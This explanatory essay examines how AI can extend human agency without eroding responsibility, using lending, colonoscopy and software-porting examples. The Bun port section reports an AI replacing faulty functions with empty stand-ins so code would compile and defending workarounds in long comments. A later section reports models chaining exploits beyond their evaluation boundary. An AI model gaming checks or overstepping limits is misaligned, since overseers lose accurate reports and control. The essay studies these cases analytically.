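# Extending human agency with AI while keeping people responsible

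## The aim and the terms it uses

"Enhancing human agency, without removing human responsibility" is an aim for artificial intelligence (AI) that a European ethics initiative called AI4People set out in 2018. It concerns people who get things done partly by letting machines judge, choose and act for them. A bank that lets software decide loan applications can serve more customers than its staff could, but there may be nobody at the bank who can tell a rejected applicant why. To meet the aim, the bank would need to serve those extra customers and also have someone who can explain its decisions to applicants.

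AI4People began in the European Parliament in February 2018, according to Taddeo and Floridi (2018) in *Science*. The philosopher Luciano Floridi chaired its scientific committee. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues published the committee's findings that November as *AI4People* (2018), which pairs four opportunities with four risks. AI can free people to develop their own lives and talents, but may devalue the skills they already have. It can raise what societies achieve, but may reduce human control. It can help people cooperate on problems such as climate change, but may nudge them until they no longer determine their own conduct. Finally, it can extend human agency, but may weaken human responsibility. Floridi and colleagues also count the underuse of AI as a loss, so they are not arguing only for caution.

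Floridi and colleagues describe AI as a growing reservoir of "smart agency" that people can have "on tap", and compare it to the arrival of engines. They hold people responsible for what sort of AI they develop, how they use it and whether they share its benefits. The risk is that nobody takes this responsibility, for which Floridi and colleagues name two causes. One is a wrong social and political framework, about which they say little. The other is a "black box" mentality, the view that AI systems for decision-making are beyond human understanding and therefore beyond human control. People may hold this view even about a system they could have understood with some effort. The paper's high-profile example is deaths caused by self-driving vehicles, and its everyday examples are automated decisions about parole and creditworthiness. Floridi and colleagues also deny that the agency people hand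 to machines must reduce their own, a claim that needs a separate argument.

Elsewhere in the same article, responsibility concerns harm already done. One of its twenty recommendations calls for a way to compensate people wronged by AI, with accountability clearly assigned to humans or organisations. A company could design its system with great care and still leave an injured person with nobody to turn to. Whether it had met the aim would depend on which sense of responsibility was meant.

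### Four degrees of mediation

An AI-mediated decision is one in which an AI system plays some part between the facts of a case and what happens to the person concerned. That part can be small or large:

- The system informs. A judge reads a risk score, then passes the sentence she thinks right.
- The system recommends. It proposes an outcome, and nothing happens until a person adopts it.
- The system decides, subject to a veto. The outcome takes effect unless a person steps in.
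- The system decides and acts. No person considers the individual case.

A recommendation and a decision under veto may look alike on a screen, but they have different results when the person does nothing. If she is ill for a day, recommendations wait for her approval, while decisions under veto all go through.

Writers on the parole case disagree about how much the tool decides. Taddeo and Floridi describe COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in American courts, as discriminating against Black and Hispanic men when "making decisions" about parole. The revised text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) says that judges decide and the tool supplies scores. It recounts a 2016 analysis of 7,000 defendants' scores, which found that they matched reoffending poorly and seemed racially biased. The entry leaves open whether those findings were correct,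 but stresses that the judges did not fully understand how the tool calculated its scores, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. Questions about a sentence go to whoever built or installed the tool if it made the decision. They can still go to the judge if the tool only informed her, though she may have only part of the answer.

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, through the levels used for self-driving cars, to scales for AI agents, which are software systems that take actions such as browsing the web or filling in forms. One such scale, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), grades an agent by the role left to its user. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for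 help. A collaborator plans and works alongside it, a consultant gives it advice and preferences, an approver gives the go-ahead in specified risky situations, and an observer can only monitor.

Their scale describes a working relationship, while the four degrees describe a single decision, so one job can involve several degrees. For example, an approver may see only the ten riskiest files of the day, with the agent making recommendations on those and deciding and acting on the rest itself. Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy, the extent to which a system is designed to run without its user, is a design choice separate from ability. A very capable agent can still stop and ask before every step. The degree of mediation is therefore a choice made by the developer, who builds the system, and the deployer, who uses it on others.

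### Agency and delegation

Agency is a person's capacity to form aims and achieve them by acting, alone or through others. Feng and colleagues use a less demanding definition that also fits machines, the capacity to formulate an intention and carry it out, where "intention" means little more than an impetus to act. They distinguish agency from autonomy with the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It may run all day without supervision, which makes it highly autonomous, but it can do very little.

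To delegate is to give another person or a machine a task and some discretion over how to do it. The principal is the person or organisation for whom the delegate acts. Floridi and colleagues propose a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which people keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves. People may hand over a decision when a reason such as efficacy outweighs the loss of control, and they should be able to take it back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.

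### Senses of responsibility

In the 1960s the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a sea captain, reprinted in Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia article *Responsibility*, to distinguish four senses of "responsible". The captain got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship with all aboard. As captain, he had a duty to keep passengers and crew safe (role responsibility). He insisted that winter storms were responsible for the loss, meaning that they caused it (causal responsibility). Doctors judged that he was responsible for his actions, meaning that he had the mental capacity to understand and control them (capacity responsibility). The courts then held him responsible, meaning legally liable (liability responsibility).

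*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) reworks Hart's list to cover decisions that machines take part in. It defines culpability as being rightly open to blame for a wrong. In Johnson's example of blame, a night guard at a bank forgets to check a door, and a burglar walks in. The guard is to blame because he was able to understand and control what he was doing, he failed in a duty, and his failure contributed to the theft.

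Answerability, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call moral accountability, means owing others an explanation of one's reasons, whether or not one is to blame. A doctor owes a patient who asks an explanation of how he reached her diagnosis, even if it is right. If the diagnosis came from an AI system he cannot understand, he may have little to tell her. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat the public form of this duty separately. A welfare office owes citizens an account of its decisions, but automation tends to move discretion from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, often at private contractors, whom citizens will never meet.

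Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thought answerability more basic than blame. On his account, responsibility is at bottom the ability to explain oneself by offering a justification or an excuse, even a bad one. The explanation has to consist of reasons. Someone whom a gust of wind throws against a stranger can say what caused the collision, but she has no reason to give for it, so she cannot answer for it. If Gardner is right, a decision that nobody can explain in terms of reasons is a loss even when it harms no one and no one is to blame.

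Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to see that things go well and to prevent harm. People can fail in it long before any accident. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that it is not her job to limit the damage they do to privacy or political freedom. The agency pair in *AI4People* is mostly about this kind of responsibility.

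Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to suffer a penalty, and the law can impose it without culpability. Johnson notes that under strict liability a company may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe. Taddeo and Floridi favour a similar model in ethics, "faultless responsibility", which holds every agent in a distributed system responsible regardless of what each intended or could control, because this pushes them all to take care. On that model, people could remain fully responsible even when none of them was at fault, which would seem strange to a reader who takes responsibility to mean culpability.

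What counts as a remedy also depends on which sense of responsibility is meant. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing harm done by groups of AI agents, aims at culpability and public accountability by producing evidence of which conduct caused what. Such evidence helps an investigator after the event, but it would do much less to make a manager take responsibility for privacy if they think it is someone else's concern.

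### The control and knowledge conditions

To be blamed for an outcome, a person must meet the control condition, which requires that she could influence what happened, and the knowledge condition, which requires that she knew, or should have known, what might happen. In Johnson's example of missing control, a driver runs a stop sign because she is having a heart attack and causes a crash. In his example of missing knowledge, someone causes an explosion by pressing a button without knowing that it will set off a bomb.

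Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces two capacities closely related to control and knowledge through Hart back to Aristotle: the capacity to grasp the considerations that bear on an action and the capacity to direct one's own behaviour. A competent adult normally has both capacities but can still lack control or knowledge in a particular case, and this is the usual difficulty with computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the person must have been free to choose, since people generally excuse someone who acted under coercion.

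The encyclopedia's account of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine of the 1980s, shows how hard it can be to meet the conditions of control and knowledge. Over two years the machine massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. Investigators found software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. Any one of these might not have been fatal without the others, so everyone involved influenced the outcome but no one controlled it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. One operator also did not know that a patient was being overdosed, because she had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and missed the signs.

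What a person should have known also changes with experience. The encyclopedia gives the example of a programmer who released a self-copying program, a "worm", onto the early internet, where it spread much faster than he had expected. Worms were new then, so his surprise was a somewhat reasonable excuse, but nobody would accept it now. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn after their release put both knowledge and control out of human reach, leaving a "responsibility gap".

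The two conditions matter more for some senses of responsibility than for others. Culpability requires both, while strict liability requires neither. A person can also owe an explanation even if the honest explanation is that she did not know.

### A loan officer and her machines

One example is a loan officer who decides on credit for small businesses. At first she works alone. She reads the accounts, talks to the owner and makes up her mind, and when she refuses a loan she can say what worried her. Her reasons may be poor, or prejudiced in ways she does not notice, but they are her own. She can handle only a few applications because each one takes hours.

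Then the bank gives her an AI score for each borrower. This is now ordinary practice. According to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), banks let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. She still makes the decision, perhaps with a better estimate of who will repay. Can she explain a refusal that rests mainly on a number she could not have worked out herself? How closely must she examine the score before she relies on it?

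Next, the system recommends an answer for each file, and she approves or changes it. She gets through many more applications in a day, with much less time for each. If a rejected applicant asks why and she replies that the system advised it, has she given a reason, or only a cause, like the gust of wind? The bank could go further and send out the system's refusals every evening unless she stops them. She would then hold a veto, and her silence would count as consent.

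Finally, she stops handling files and instead writes a lending policy that sets out what income counts, how much risk the bank will bear and which cases should come back to a person. An AI agent applies the policy to thousands of applicants. Parts of this arrangement exist. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) reported that TD's first AI agent gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications. Upstart (2026), whose models serve more than 100 banks and credit unions, says over 90% of its loans are fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart". That wording doesn't rule out intervention by a lender's own staff.

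In 2024, full autonomy was rare in British finance. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that 2% of the AI uses in the survey behind the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) involved fully autonomous decisions, while 55% involved some automated decision-making. The survey counted uses rather than decisions, so a system that handled a million applications would have had the same weight as one that handled ten.

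By this stage the loan officer's policy affects more people than she could have met in a career, and she meets none of them. Suppose the agent follows her policy and refuses a loan to a sound business that she would have approved after an hour's conversation. She did not know of the case, but she chose the policy and could have written a different one. Is she to blame for the refusal, or does she only owe the owner an explanation? Could she give one, or would it have to come from the bank or the agent's developer? If the refusal was unlawful, who pays?

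## What it means to extend a person's agency

A loan officer who writes lending policy for an AI agent affects far more businesses than she did when she read every file herself. Whether she has more agency depends on which aspect of agency we mean. She has gained reach, because she can now achieve ends that were too large for her before, such as sound lending across a whole region. She may have lost say, meaning influence over how those ends are achieved, because the agent settles thousands of details that she never sees. Her judgement, the trained ability to tell a good borrower from a bad one, might improve if the agent shows her patterns across thousands of loans, or decline if she stops reading accounts.

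Reach is different from productivity, which is output per hour of work. If a bank triples a loan officer's quota when the software arrives, she processes three times as many loans, which extends the bank's reach but brings her no closer to an aim of her own.

Agency also differs from personal autonomy, which means governing yourself by your own values, free of other people's control. A hermit who grows his own food has plenty of autonomy but can bring about very little. A person can also have agency without autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, points out that someone can act effectively on values instilled through coercion or manipulation.

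### Acting through others

In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his 1984 Dewey Lectures, the economist Amartya Sen looked at people from two perspectives, their well-being and their agency. Well-being is how good a person's life is, and agency is her pursuit of whatever goals she has, including goals that do her no good. A hunger striker may gain in agency while her well-being collapses. Sen argued that neither perspective can be reduced to the other. Agency freedom is the freedom to bring about the things one values and tries to produce.

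Sen did not require people to do everything themselves. Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, ranks four of his concepts by how strongly they involve the person, using the example of a citizen who wants peace in another country:

- Control freedom. She negotiates the ceasefire herself and makes sure that it takes hold.
- Instrumental agency success. She plays some part, for example by campaigning or lobbying.
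- Effective freedom. Her representatives secure peace, partly because they know that she and others want it.
- Realised agency success. Peace comes, whether or not she had anything to do with it.

Effective freedom matters most for delegation. On Keleher's reading, it has three conditions: the person gets what she wanted, whoever holds the "levers of control" acts as she would have chosen, and they do so because she would have chosen it. Executors meet all three when they carry out a dead man's will, but a politician who works for peace only because she owns oil shares fails the third, even if her voters are delighted with the result.

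Keleher objects that realised success should not count as agency. If Alex wants a chocolate cake and Bailey bakes one by mistake after picking up the wrong mix, Alex's goal is achieved without Alex exercising any power. Similarly, suppose a software lending agent turns down risky borrowers because its developer built in a cautious default, and the loan officer happens to be cautious too. She gets the lending she wanted by luck. One way to check whether a result like this was luck is to ask whether the agent would have lent differently if she had wanted something different.

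Having more say isn't always better. In Keleher's example, someone who posts a letter doesn't want to choose the van, road and airport it goes through, and her life would be worse if she had to. But access to a service is different from control over it. Keleher describes a woman who lives in a comfortable house with plenty to eat, but isn't allowed to choose her clothes or invite a guest to dinner, and could lose everything when her husband dies.

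Even if a machine always chose exactly what its user would have chosen, she might still lose something by letting it choose. Sen (1987) notes in *Freedom of Choice* that standard economics values a consumer's options only by the one she picks, which implies that taking away all the others leaves her as well off as before. He argues that economists often conflate whether such a change harms her interests with whether it reduces her freedom. It clearly reduces her freedom, but whether she should mind depends on whether freedom has value beyond what it produces.

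The psychologist Albert Bandura distinguished three kinds of agency. Personal agency is acting directly on things within one's control. Proxy agency is getting someone better equipped, such as a lawyer, to secure a result on one's behalf. Collective agency is pooling knowledge and acting together. People use proxies for things beyond their powers, such as surgery, and for things they could learn to do but would rather not. A good proxy extends a client's reach and, if it follows her wishes, leaves her a fair amount of say, but it gives her no practice. Someone whose accountant has done her taxes well for twenty years may know no more about tax than when she started.

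### The claim that delegation is not zero-sum

Floridi and colleagues hold that the agency people have and the agency they delegate to autonomous systems are not zero-sum, "either pragmatically or ethically", meaning that a gain for machines need not be an equal loss for people. They argue that thoughtfully developed AI can improve and multiply the possibilities for human action, as systems made up of people already do. Their example is peer-to-peer lending, in which many individuals lend directly to borrowers whom a bank might have served. They add that designers can build "facilitating frameworks" into the functions people delegate, making morally good outcomes more likely.

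Taken literally, the claim that the relation between delegation and agency is not zero-sum needs only one case in which people delegate something and end up with more agency than before. Peer-to-peer lending is such a case if a small saver can now fund a stranger's business. One case doesn't show that most delegation works this way, and Floridi and colleagues make their conclusion depend on thoughtful development.

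The premise about facilitating frameworks supports a different conclusion. A lending site that steers savers towards deserving borrowers may do a lot of good, but the savers might have had other borrowers in mind, and good outcomes are not the same as agency, as the cake shows. Floridi and colleagues give a partial answer elsewhere in their article, when they discuss "self-nudging". A person who sets an alarm clock, or stops buying chocolate because she has chosen to diet, is steering herself, and they regard this as the only kind of nudging that preserves autonomy. By that standard, the lending site's framework would preserve autonomy if the savers chose it, but would need another defence if the site's designers chose it for them.

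Whether the claim is true also depends on whether it is about reach, say or judgement. It is clearly true of reach, since people with engines or software can do things that nobody could do before, and the machine's contribution doesn't reduce theirs.

Using AI to extend a person's say over decisions is difficult, because the more the machine decides on any single question, the less the person generally does. But the number of questions isn't fixed. A loan officer who stops deciding individual cases can start deciding what the bank should count as income, which she may never have had time to consider. She has more say overall if the questions she decides matter more to her than those she gives up, and if she chooses which ones to give up.

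Judgement does not pass from people to a machine when the machine takes over a task. When a machine reads accounts, for example, people may lose that skill through lack of practice, or they may improve because the machine teaches them something. Which of these happens is an empirical question. Floridi and colleagues themselves warn that loss of skill in fields such as medical diagnosis and aviation could leave society exposed when AI malfunctions or is attacked.

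### A million lines in eleven days

In May 2026, AI greatly extended what the programmer Jarred Sumner could do. He had written the first version of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript software, alone in a year, using a programming language called Zig. By 2026 Bun had grown to 535,496 lines and suffered from crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of the mistakes that caused these problems, but translating the whole program looked impossible. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that the translation would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year, with no time to fix or add anything else, and says the team would never have done it. Using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, he finished in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 at the model's public prices. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun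 five months earlier, so Sumner was writing about his employer's model.

He first decided to translate the whole program at once and to keep the Rust as close as possible to the Zig, which preserved the program's design and let him use its existing tests. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns in the Zig code into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on 3 of the 1,448 files, he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy would translate, at least two others would look for mistakes without seeing the translator's reasoning, and another would apply the corrections. At their peak, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

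Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading output and watching for problems. When he found one, he changed the instructions and left the code to Claude. Once, when he wanted the code to compile, Claude removed the errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. It also began to defend its workarounds in long comments. He told the copies of Claude doing the reviewing to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

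Sumner set the aim, made the two decisions, arranged the translators and reviewers, and decided to adopt the result. He and Claude worked out the guide together. Claude wrote the Rust, but much of what it expresses was already in the Zig that Sumner and his colleagues had written. Willison (2026) called the port "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", which is praise for the process rather than for any particular line of code.

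The change added just over a million lines, so to read them all in 11 days, Sumner would have had to read one every second without sleeping. He says that he read a lot of the code next to the original, and otherwise checked that the reviewing copies were catching real discrepancies. He also argues that anyone who understands the Zig understands the Rust, and for most of the program this is convincing. If a user asks why Bun treats a certain kind of file as it does, someone on the team can explain it, because the answer hasn't changed since April.

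The argument fails where the two languages treat similar-looking code differently. Most of the 19 known bugs that the port introduced came from such places. In one, the instruction to add a file to a list was inside a safety check. Zig runs that kind of check in every version of a program, but Rust drops it from released versions, so the file was never added. A programmer relying on her knowledge of the Zig code would have misread that line.

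Another regression is more troubling for anyone who wants explanations. The original Zig code set the size of a certain storage block at 2,048. Claude wrote 64, with a comment saying the number was a placeholder until a later phase of the work. Nobody replaced it, which cut the number of long file names that Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects needed more. If a user had asked why the limit was 270,272, the team could have traced the cause but couldn't have given a reason, because nobody had chosen that limit. Sumner could still have said why he trusted the process that let the number through. He had two reviewers for every change and well over a million automatic checks, none of which he had skipped or deleted.

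He also relied on judgement he had developed before the port. He had written his first line of Zig in 2021 and knew the program from the beginning, which must have helped him notice when Claude's output looked wrong. The port does not show whether someone without those years of experience could have supervised it, or whether engineers who only supervise will ever gain such knowledge. It is a single success, reported by the person who achieved it. He also had an existing program to copy and an unusually large set of tests, neither of which would be available to someone designing something new.

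### What people hand over in conversation

Unlike Sumner, people who ask an assistant what to say to a partner may not be sure what they want or whether they are getting it. For such cases, Sharma and colleagues, from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, offer a definition of disempowerment. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values.

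Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might press her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above nature. Or she might be short of time and ask it to draft her comment to the authorities, and the draft might misstate her position. In this last case she still sees the facts clearly, knows what she values and is able to write a comment, but if she sends the draft, the authorities won't learn what she actually thinks.

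Sharma and colleagues had Claude models rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so the models mostly rated potential, meaning whether a conversation took a form in which disempowerment could easily happen. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which the assistant confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up some 40% of all use.

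When people handed over actions to the assistant, it most often wrote a complete script. Users asked what to say, accepted the text with a word like "perfect", and came back for the next instruction. Some who had sent such messages to partners or relatives regretted it at once and told Claude "it wasn't me". In Sen's terms, they controlled whether to send the message, but it was not what they would have chosen to say. Signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%. The researchers treat these as minimum figures because many people never notice such effects or never return to mention them.

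Users were also more likely than average to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. A company that trained its assistant only on immediate approval could therefore teach it to take decisions away from users while they appeared satisfied.

People sent regrettable messages on friends' advice long before they had chatbots, and the study has no comparison group to show whether they now do so more often. Each rating covers only one transcript, so the ratings can't show how months of sending scripted messages affect someone's ability to write their own. Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test of accuracy on a four-level scale.

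How much control users keep depends partly on how developers make the assistant behave. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) define agency as the capacity to "willfully shape" one's future by acting. In *HumanAgencyBench*, they tested 25 language models for six behaviours that they consider supportive of agency. One language model wrote 500 simulated user messages for each behaviour, and another graded the replies, starting from ten points and deducting for faults.

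| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Holds an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, at some cost in money or other benefits | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
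| Encourage learning | Asks for help with a problem, without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

A model protects a user's say in decisions by asking clarifying questions, respecting unusual values and leaving major decisions to her. It supports her judgement by correcting misinformation and encouraging learning. The same model could do well on one of these behaviours and badly on another. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall and were the best at leaving major decisions to the user (59.5%), but they were the worst at respecting unusual values (25.1%). On major decisions, OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8% and its GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores don't show how current products behave. The gaps between models from the same company suggest that developers can choose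 to build in support for agency, and that it doesn't come automatically with greater ability.

Some of the scoring is open to dispute. If a tired user explicitly asks the model to choose between two jobs, and it picks one in line with what she cares about, she has kept most of her effective freedom. Yet the model would lose points on the benchmark for helping her. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their criteria are not objective and ask developers not to treat the scores as targets. When 468 people rated a sample of the replies, they agreed only weakly with one another (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), perhaps because they rushed or because they had different ideas of what supports agency. The tests also use only single messages from imaginary users, and they measure how assistants behave but not what happens to anyone's agency afterwards.

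### Judgement without practice

The best-known evidence on how AI affects a professional's own skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Her detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, is a standard measure of her performance, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI systems can mark suspected growths on her screen as she works. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that they raise the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

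*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) examined how doctors performed when the AI was off. Four Polish centres had introduced AI in late 2021, in a trial where the date of the examination determined whether it was on. The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly three months before the introduction with those from the three months after it. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the AI. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

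Before they started using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The rate with the system on was 25.3%, which is not clearly different from the same doctors' rate a few months earlier, before anyone had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors getting worse at working without AI may partly explain the large gains in the randomised trials. If exposure to AI has this effect, a trial that compares doctors' work with and without the system will exaggerate what it adds.

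The study compared results before and after AI was introduced, with no clinics that went without it throughout, so other changes may have affected the results. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The study had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they do much of the inspection, so rushing could explain part of the drop. The two centres whose rates fell most had started with the highest rates, and unusually high figures tend to fall back by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

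Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Someone who is used to prompts may look less hard when there are none, and may recover after a few weeks without them. Budzyń and colleagues suppose that doctors become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work unaided. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and a study in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected help from a computer. Both findings fit a lapse of attention and are close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Changing the rota might fix a lapse of attention, whereas lost skill would take retraining. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that no established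 solution exists. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work both with and without AI, in a random order.

AI can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Sturgeon and colleagues cite research in which conversations with a language model substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But a person could leave such a conversation with more accurate beliefs about one subject and be no better at assessing the next theory she meets.

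### Skill and answering for a decision

People can lose some skills without losing agency. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. In their view, she is not disempowered, because she can still see the world accurately and act on her values. She also isn't expected to vouch for the accuracy of the satellites.

A person whose job is to approve a machine's decisions can lose the skill needed to answer for them. Suppose the loan officer has spent three years approving recommendations and has stopped reading accounts. When a business owner asks why the bank refused her, the officer can pass on the system's reason, which is that her income is too irregular. But to judge whether that is a good reason to refuse a business that sells Christmas trees, the officer needs the skill she has stopped using. Without it, she can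 hardly defend the system's reason or admit that it is wrong, and she must be able to do one or the other to answer for the refusal.

Her loss of skill also complicates blame. If she approves a bad refusal because she can no longer recognise one, she is partly excused, since by then she could not easily have known. The excuse is weaker if she saw her skill fading and did nothing. The bank does not share this excuse, because it planned her work and could have kept some files for her to decide without the system. This would take the bank more time, and the system might have decided those files just as well, but the practice would keep her able to take responsibility for the other decisions.

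## Acting through a machine: delegation, honesty and blame

When the loan officer passes a bakery's application to a junior clerk, she gives him the task of deciding whether the bakery gets its loan. She also gives him discretion, because he must judge for himself how much weight to give one bad winter, and authority, because his decision counts as the bank's. He takes on a duty to answer for that decision. If he refuses the loan and the baker or the loan officer asks why, he must give his reasons, and he may face consequences if they are poor.

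*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, includes all of these parts in its definition. It defines intelligent delegation as a series of decisions about who does what. These decisions also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, set roles and boundaries, make the delegator's intent clear and give the parties grounds for trust. The paper distinguishes "atomic execution", in which an agent follows a strict specification for a narrow job, from "open-ended delegation", in which the agent may break up an objective and choose its own sub-goals.

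An AI agent can take on a task and use discretion where its instructions leave something open. The bank can also give it authority, by letting its approvals release money and sending its refusals on the bank's letterhead. When an agent gives part of its job to another agent, Tomašev and colleagues want it to pass on only the permissions that part needs.

The duty to answer to others is harder to delegate. In *Asymmetric Communication*, a philosophical paper on language models, Fenoglio (2026) argues that only someone whom others can challenge and penalise can make a commitment. On this view, making a model more capable brings it no closer to owing anyone an answer, because it still has no position among people who hold one another to account. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

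If the baker asks a lending agent why it refused her, it will write a clear paragraph about cash flow, but that paragraph may not describe what produced the refusal. Tomašev and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning does not always match its internal state. Clerks rationalise too, but a clerk who cites irregular income has committed himself to treating the next seasonal business the same way, and his manager can hold him to it. If the agent treats that business differently, somebody at the bank has to notice the inconsistency and correct it.

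This makes the word "transfer" in the DeepMind definition misleading for machines. When a person or company delegates a task, the delegate becomes answerable for it and the delegator remains so. If A hires B, B hires C, and C's mistake costs A money, Tomašev and colleagues would have A claim from B, and B from C, and would not let B escape by blaming C. For long chains of AI agents, which no user could be expected to audit, they propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. An agent can stop and ask on its own, but it can accept liability only if somebody has put money behind it, such as the deposit that Tomašev and colleagues want delegates to lodge before they start work. The deposit could compensate a baker who wrongly lost a loan, but she would still need a person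 to explain the decision to her.

### A tool, an employee and an agent

According to an old legal maxim, whoever acts through another person acts themselves. It underlies vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their staff commit at work. It also rules out a familiar moral excuse, so a landlord who sends someone to frighten a tenant cannot defend himself by saying he never went near her. The maxim isn't needed for tools, because a man who breaks a window with a hammer has clearly broken it himself.

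| | Spreadsheet | Junior clerk | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Calculates what the user specifies | Decides the file | Decides the file |
| Discretion | None | Fills gaps in his instructions | Fills gaps in its instructions |
| Authority | None | Can commit the bank, within limits | Can commit the bank, within its permissions |
| Duty to answer | Stays with the user | His own, alongside his manager's | Stays with people at the bank and the developer |

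An AI agent is hard to compare to a tool because it uses discretion. If a spreadsheet gives the wrong total, someone typed a wrong figure or wrote a wrong formula. But if an agent refuses a loan to a Christmas tree seller because the seller's income is too irregular, perhaps nobody at the bank had ever decided how to treat such applicants. Treating the agent as a tool makes the refusal the loan officer's own decision, yet she can truthfully say that she never made it and would have decided differently.

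An AI agent is more like an employee than a spreadsheet in that it uses discretion. Managers know that their clerks will sometimes decide differently from them, and they accept this so that they don't have to read every file. But they can accept it partly because the clerks also answer for their decisions, which an AI agent cannot do any more than a spreadsheet can. If a bank's loan officer uses an agent, nobody will explain its choices unless the officer or someone else at the bank takes on that duty.

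### Extension, partner or working dog

Fenoglio argues that so-called agentic AI is "delegated human agency" that passes through a computer, rather than an agent comparable to a clerk. People set the objectives, limits, standards of success and stopping conditions, and the system picks operations within them. Fenoglio tests the idea on a security incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026. Models under evaluation chained unforeseen exploits to reach a narrow benchmark goal and went beyond their intended boundary before human monitors intervened. Fenoglio calls this unsupervised execution. People had chosen the goal, the permissions and the boundary, and people answered for the breach.

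That is a convincing case for holding people accountable rather than the machine, but it is less useful for deciding which people. One person set the benchmark, another configured the permissions, and a third may have built the model. Owing an explanation also doesn't make any of them culpable.

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, grants machines more agency and says more about which people are responsible. He grades agency by what an agent can do. The most basic agent pursues a goal in response to its surroundings, as a simple robot does when it looks for objects of a certain shape and drops them in a bucket. A more advanced agent also follows rules, and may do so under an authority who can stop it or take over. A responsible agent can also understand criticism and either defend its conduct or change it. Nyholm argues that a self-driving car has all of these kinds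 of agency except responsible agency.

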